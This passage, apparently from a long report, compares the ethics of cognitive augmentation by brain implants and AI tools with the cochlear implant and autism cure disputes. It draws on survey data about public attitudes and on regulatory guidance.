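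China's 2024 ethics guidelines for BCI research, which are not law, address augmentation directly. They give priority to restoring lost abilities, but allow researchers to explore non-medical uses, such as improving attention, sleep or memory, under strict supervision and where there is a clear benefit. Researchers should obtain informed consent, with guardians consenting for children. The guidelines are more permissive than UNESCO's advice and more explicit than anything the FDA has published on augmentation.

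### The gap around AI tools

Almost none of these rules cover ordinary AI tools. The FDA does not regulate a chatbot that helps write a report, because it isn't a medical device. Privacy laws protect some of what people type into a chatbot, but not as neural data. UNESCO's advice on consent at work covers a headset that tracks a worker's attention, but not a writing assistant that an employer expects everyone to use. UNESCO's separate 2021 recommendation on AI and the rules some governments now have for powerful models deal mostly with the safety and fairness of the systems. They give office workers no general right to do their jobs without AI.

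## Where the comparison with cognitive augmentation holds and where it fails

Scholars compared the cochlear implant with human enhancement before Neuralink operated on anyone. Lee (2016), in *Cochlear Implantation, Enhancements, Transhumanism and Posthumanism*, uses the dispute over implanting deaf children to think about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed ordinary human limits. Lee groups the ethical questions under autonomy, identity, futures and community, and argues that people who fear being pushed towards a "posthuman" future could borrow ideas from the implant dispute by analogy.

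People who decline cognitive augmentation could borrow the argument against cochlear implants, but it only works if similar facts support it. The National Association of the Deaf could point to a language, schools and adults who were content without hearing. Someone who declines a memory implant can point to billions of people who manage without one. This is even stronger evidence that life without the device can be good, but those billions don't form a community that the device would break up.

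In *Human, Non-Human, and Beyond* (2015), the media scholars Ochsner, Spöhrer and Stock argue that the implant has no fixed meaning and that what it is depends on who is dealing with it. Some Deaf critics saw it as dehumanising. In 1997 the publication *The Broadcaster* illustrated an article against implants with a crying girl whose face was half metal and cables. Families tell the opposite story in videos of a child's device being switched on. One of these, of an eight-month-old boy reacting to his mother's voice, had over four million views in six years. The videos usually leave out the long training that follows, and most have no subtitles or signing, so deaf people are evidently not the intended audience.

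Enno Park, a German programmer who lost his hearing late, accepts the cochlear implant but wants it to do more than restore normal hearing. He would like to hear ultrasound so that he could listen to bats. Park helped found an association of self-described cyborgs, which defends implant users' rights and looks for ways to hack their devices. He did not have ultrasonic hearing when Ochsner and colleagues wrote, but if he got it, the same operation that restores most patients' hearing would augment his.

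The bioethicist Anna Wexler raised a related difficulty at a panel covered by Massive Science. Enhancement usually means going above the norm, but Deaf critics dispute what the norm is. Winsby's interviewee gives the conventional answer for intelligence. Doctors define intellectual disability as an IQ below 70, so any gain below that line is treatment, and raising somebody from 80 to 120 is enhancement. But if restoration means giving people an ability that most others have, raising somebody from 80 to 100 is restoration too. A company that wanted to sell an implant as treatment would have reason to prefer the second definition.

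Direct criticism of the comparison is hard to find. The strongest objections come from general work on enhancement and from checking the features of the implant dispute one at a time.

| Feature of the implant dispute | Brain implants for healthy people | AI tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parents make a choice the child can't undo | Partly: surgery, but no known need to act in infancy | Weakly: a child can stop, but not regain lost practice |
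| The device arrives as a medical treatment | Yes, so far | No |
| People who decline come under pressure | Probably (forecast) | Yes, in some workplaces |
| Users depend on the maker | Yes | Partly: they can switch |
| A group denies that it needs fixing | Not yet, except some disabled and autistic people | Same |
| The device gives an ability most people have | No | Mostly no |
| A language community could shrink | No | No |
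| Objectors are a small minority | No, at least at first | Not yet |
| Users gain no advantage over everybody else | No | No |

### What the cases share

Parents of a deaf baby can't avoid an irreversible choice, because the sensitive period for language passes while they wait. Nobody has found a similar period for raising memory or attention above the normal range, so the parents of a healthy child could presumably wait until the child was old enough to decide. The cases would be much more alike if a memory implant worked best in a young brain, as cochlear implants do. Software is easier to give up than an implant, but a teenager who stops using a writing assistant will still have missed years of practice at writing.

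The clearest similarity is the medical route to market. Cochlear implants went to adults first and then to younger and younger children, and brain implants are starting with paralysed people. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), 77% of US adults favoured brain chips that let paralysed people move, 64% favoured chips to treat age-related mental decline, and only 25% favoured chips for searching the internet by thought. A shift from treatment to augmentation seems most likely with chips for age-related decline, because forgetting is very common in old age and a device that helps a 75-year-old might also sharpen the memory of a healthy 45-year-old. AI tools did not follow the medical route, as their makers offered them to everybody at once.

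The comparison also holds for pressure on people who decline. Parents who refused cochlear implants for their children have faced it from clinics and, in Michigan, in court. For brain chips, such pressure is still a forecast. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread. With AI tools, the pressure comes mainly from employers and colleagues, and workers who give in don't need surgery.

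Cochlear implant users' dependence on the maker carries over almost completely to brain implants. Park complained that implant companies charged too much for a cable and supplied an outdated remote control that a smartphone could replace. He also wanted to decide how his own implant was programmed, but the makers keep the system closed. Ochsner and colleagues point out that the makers' reasons are not only commercial, since audiologists have to adjust the device carefully. Park knows that hacking it could injure his hearing nerve. The blind users of the Argus II had a worse problem, because its maker stopped supporting the device. By contrast, a user whose AI tool disappears can usually switch to a rival's the same day.

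The comparison is weakest on Deaf critics' claim that they did not need fixing. They were responding to doctors who thought something was wrong with them. Doctors don't consider an ordinary memory a defect, so people who decline augmentation have no diagnosis to reject. If most people's memories improved, doctors might start to diagnose an unaugmented memory as a defect.

### Where they part

The cochlear implant restores an ability, and most people think restoration is good. This put Deaf critics at a disadvantage, because the public saw them as keeping children from hearing. Critics of augmentation, by contrast, begin with public support. In the Pew survey, 56% of Americans said widespread use of brain chips to process information faster would be a bad idea for society, while 13% said it would be a good one, and 63% called it meddling with nature in a way that crosses a line.

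Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues tested the same preference experimentally in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (2026). They gave each of 1,142 Germans one of twelve descriptions of a futuristic wearable brain-computer interface. The device helped with sight, hand control or concentration, and was meant either to restore a lost ability or to maintain, improve or expand an average one. People were more willing to use the device, and to see others use it, when it restored a lost ability. They were less willing when it helped with concentration than when it helped with sight or hand control. How fair and morally right people found each use accounted for both differences.

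The effects were modest. Participants' average willingness was 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint, but they were not imagining brain surgery. Some of the researchers work for Volkswagen, which may want to sell such devices to drivers.

A British survey suggests that the objection to cognitive uses may not be general. *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues, 2025) asked 806 adults which kinds of BCI they would consider, and let them choose more than one. For complete paralysis, 632 would consider an implant. For better memory or attention, only 103 would, but 390 would consider a device that needed no surgery. For the same purpose, 364 ruled out any device, compared with 463 for strength or speed. Surgery seems to have put respondents off at least as much as augmentation did. They were volunteers, two-thirds of them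 atheists and two-thirds graduates, so they may have valued mental ability more than most people do.

The second difference is in what a community could lose. A shrinking signing community loses people to talk to, but people who decline augmentation would still share a language with everybody else. They might instead be harmed by schools and employers designing work for people who have the device. A few religious communities that limit technology, such as the Amish, are closer to the Deaf case, because they have their own schools and customs, and children could leave them for good.

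Signers were always a tiny minority, whereas people without brain implants would at first be nearly everybody. In a February 2024 YouGov survey of adults in 17 countries and territories, 20% said they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain if the technology reached the market. The figure was 11% in the United States and Britain. A majority can vote for restrictions that Deaf organisations could only request. But if augmentation became common, people who declined it could become a minority without the schools, clubs and associations that Deaf people had built before the implant existed. This is a forecast, and it depends on devices that nobody has built yet.

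The most important difference is that augmentation could give people an advantage over others. Cochlear implants didn't put deaf children ahead of hearing ones, so hearing families lost nothing when a deaf neighbour got one. But suppose 100 graduates apply for ten jobs awarded on test scores, and a brain implant reliably raises those scores. The first few to get the implant could take jobs from people without it. If all 100 have the surgery and gain equally, the same ten people get the jobs as would have without it.

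Sparrow, in *Enhancement and obsolescence*, adds that enhancements would go out of date, as cameras and computers do. People born a few years later would have better ones and overtake those who had enhanced themselves earlier. Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race" and concludes that it might be rational to prefer that some enhancements not exist. He does not think the argument applies to every enhancement. It is weaker where one person's improvement benefits others, as when a better researcher finds a cure, and 59% of Americans in the Pew survey expected brain chips to bring innovation and problem-solving. It is also weaker for software, which its makers can update for everybody overnight. Still, 57% expected brain chips to widen the gap between rich and poor, and 10% expected them to narrow it.

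Objectors to cognitive augmentation can reasonably ask for different protections than objectors to cochlear implants could. A Deaf family that refused an implant lost only possible friends and classmates when other families chose one, but a family that refuses augmentation may have a child who is worse off because other parents accepted it. In the United States, Deaf organisations and surgeons eventually came to agree that each family's choice should be respected. That principle would protect a family that refuses augmentation from surgery but not from competition.

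### Possible lines of division

Any account of who would oppose augmentation is a forecast, because the surveys mostly cover devices that don't exist. Nearly two-thirds of the British sample had never heard of BCIs before the survey. In the United States, at least, opposition did not fall as the technology advanced. Two-thirds of Americans did not want a brain chip for better concentration in Pew's 2016 survey, compared with 78% in the 2022 report, though the two questions were similar rather than identical.

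#### Parents

Parents could divide over cognitive augmentation, with some wanting every advantage for their child and others thinking a healthy child should be left alone. The closest evidence is about treatment rather than augmentation. *Knowledge, attitudes, and perspectives on gene therapy for Fragile X syndrome* (2026) reports that 323 of 342 caregivers (94%) would consider gene therapy for this inherited condition, which often causes intellectual disability. Most hearing parents in Britain likewise chose cochlear implants for their deaf children once the implants were established.

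But these parents wanted to treat a condition, and their willingness to do that is weak evidence that they would augment a healthy child's mind with an implant. No survey seems to have asked a large sample of parents about augmentation. Parents also wouldn't have that choice in countries that follow UNESCO's advice against non-medical use in children. They will probably disagree sooner about AI tools for homework, since they can allow or forbid those without a surgeon.

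#### Workers and students

For Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata*, 20 members of the British public met three times in March 2026, heard from specialists and discussed devices that record or stimulate the brain. The UK's data protection regulator had commissioned the jury. Many jurors opposed using brain data to track employees' focus or students' productivity. They feared unfair dismissals and bias against older or neurodiverse people, and doubted that employees or students could freely withdraw consent. Many accepted the same kind of device to detect tiredness in people who drive or operate heavy machinery.

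The dispute over cognitive augmentation is likely to be between people who wear a device and people who control its data, rather than between users and non-users. American legislators have anticipated part of it. According to Pew, some states have already banned employers from requiring workers to have microchips or other implants.

Twenty jurors are too few to represent a country, and they were judging monitoring more than augmentation. Most did not want a blanket ban. People's behaviour so far also suggests less resistance. About half of US employees use AI at work at least occasionally, and there has been no organised refusal comparable to the Deaf protests of the 1990s. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026) reports that 39% of 500 US consumers were interested in non-surgical brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, though the survey was run by Andreessen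 Horowitz, a venture capital firm with an interest in finding a market.

#### Disabled people who need the devices

Disabled people who want implants could come into conflict with critics whose objections to augmentation slow the whole field down. The desire for implants is strong. In *Perception of brain-computer interface implantation surgery for motor, sensory, and autonomic restoration*, Lin, Tran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 people living with a stroke or a spinal cord injury. Of these, 70% were very or moderately likely to accept an operation that would let them grasp and release objects, and 79% to accept one that would let them stand. For control of the bladder and bowels, the figure was 98% among those affected. The severity of their disability made no clear difference.

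The cochlear implant's main critics were people who had lived with deafness, whereas people with paralysis seem to be among the main supporters of brain implants. However, Lin and colleagues recruited respondents through clinics and support groups, where they were likely to meet people working hard on their recovery. They also expect far fewer people to have the surgery than said they would. Of those surveyed, 77% worried about the risks of the operation and 62% about long-term use and durability.

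Opposition to augmentation also needn't become opposition to treatment, since Americans in the Pew survey separated the two sharply. The conflict would become serious if regulators couldn't separate them, for instance because the same implant did both. In the survey, 65% said people getting brain chips should play a major role in setting standards for them, and 64% said doctors should, compared with 46% for the makers and 44% for federal agencies. Pew reports no figure for people who decline an implant, an omission a Deaf organisation would have noticed.

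#### Religious or cultural refusers

Religion divides Americans on this subject more clearly than anything else Pew reports. Among highly religious adults, 81% said that brain chips for better thinking cross a line, compared with 50% of the least religious. 79% of white evangelical Protestants agreed, while 61% of atheists saw the chips as another way people try to better themselves. If people ever organise to refuse augmentation, American churches are a plausible base because they already have members, schools and lawyers.

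Several things count against this forecast. The YouGov survey found the most interest in India (38%, urban sample), Indonesia (35%, online sample) and the United Arab Emirates (35%). None of these countries is notably secular, so religion itself may matter less than what American churches teach about nature and the body. Most Republicans worried more that government would regulate brain chips too much than too little, while most Democrats had the opposite worry, so religious conservatives who dislike the chips might still not support a ban. People who disapprove of surgery also won't necessarily disapprove of software. AI tools can be switched off and require no surgery, and about six in ten Americans said the first condition would make chips more acceptable, while 53% said the same of the second.

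### Autism as a second comparison

Autism is a developmental condition that affects communication, behaviour and the senses. A "cure" would change how a person thinks rather than what they hear, which makes autism a closer comparison than deafness for cognitive augmentation. Autistic people have also objected to the idea of a cure, much as Deaf people have. In the essay *Don't Mourn for Us*, quoted in Kennedy Krieger Institute's *The 'C' Word in Autism*, the autistic activist Jim Sinclair wrote that "autism is a way of being". Sinclair told parents that when they prayed for a cure, autistic people heard a wish that they would cease to exist.

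In autism advocacy, as with implants, parents organised first, and their children disagreed with them when they grew up. Ari Ne'eman, who co-founded the Autistic Self Advocacy Network in 2006, told The Transmitter that public discussion of autism was unprecedented at the time, but no autistic people were represented in it. Deaf organisations had made the same complaint about the approval of implants for children.

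Surveys partly confirm the division between parents and autistic people. *Exploring community perspectives on autism genetics research* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which 83% of autistic participants thought genetic testing could increase discrimination and 49% opposed it altogether. *A Survey-Based Study Investigating Opinions on Genetic Research Among Swedish Autistic Individuals* (2026) found that 47% of parents and 33% of autistic people were positive about genetic research "to a very large extent". Among the autistic respondents, 61% worried a good deal about misuse.

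But a third of the autistic Swedes were very positive, and 67% of the parents feared that the research would lead people to select against fetuses likely to be autistic. The study describes the parents as more concerned about this than the autistic group. *Deficit difference or both* likewise notes that some autistic people want a cure. Parents also disagree with one another. In *Contributing to an autism biobank*, support for genetic testing was clearest among parents whose children also had an intellectual disability. Yet the parents interviewed for *What do parents of nonverbal and minimally verbal autistic children think* did not want genomic research to aim at eradication or cure, though they would welcome work on sensory difficulties and on why some children don't speak. These are small groups of volunteers, but they suggest that many people object to the goal of removing autism while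 wanting help with particular problems.

Unlike Deaf people, autistic people have no language of their own that passes from one generation to the next, their movement grew up mainly on the internet, and there is no single operation to argue about. Some autistic people write essays against a cure and others can't say what they want, so no organisation can easily speak for all of them. The same problem would arise with devices for attention or social skills, which companies could offer to both autistic and non-autistic people. Some members of the British jury, including neurodivergent ones, imagined devices that could transform how people learn, while others feared that employers would use brain data to discriminate.

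The dispute is still active. The Transmitter's *Private initiative invests $450 million in autism research* (2026) describes a programme that focuses on developing treatments and on profound autism, the kind with the greatest need for care. A few weeks earlier, a US federal committee had approved its plan for autism research and services, and a broad group of organisations that regularly disagree about research priorities jointly objected. According to Pitney's *Major Autism Organizations Criticize IACC Process* (2026), some of them liked parts of the plan, but they all complained that committee members had received the last 4,100 pages of public comments, nearly half the total, only the day before the vote.
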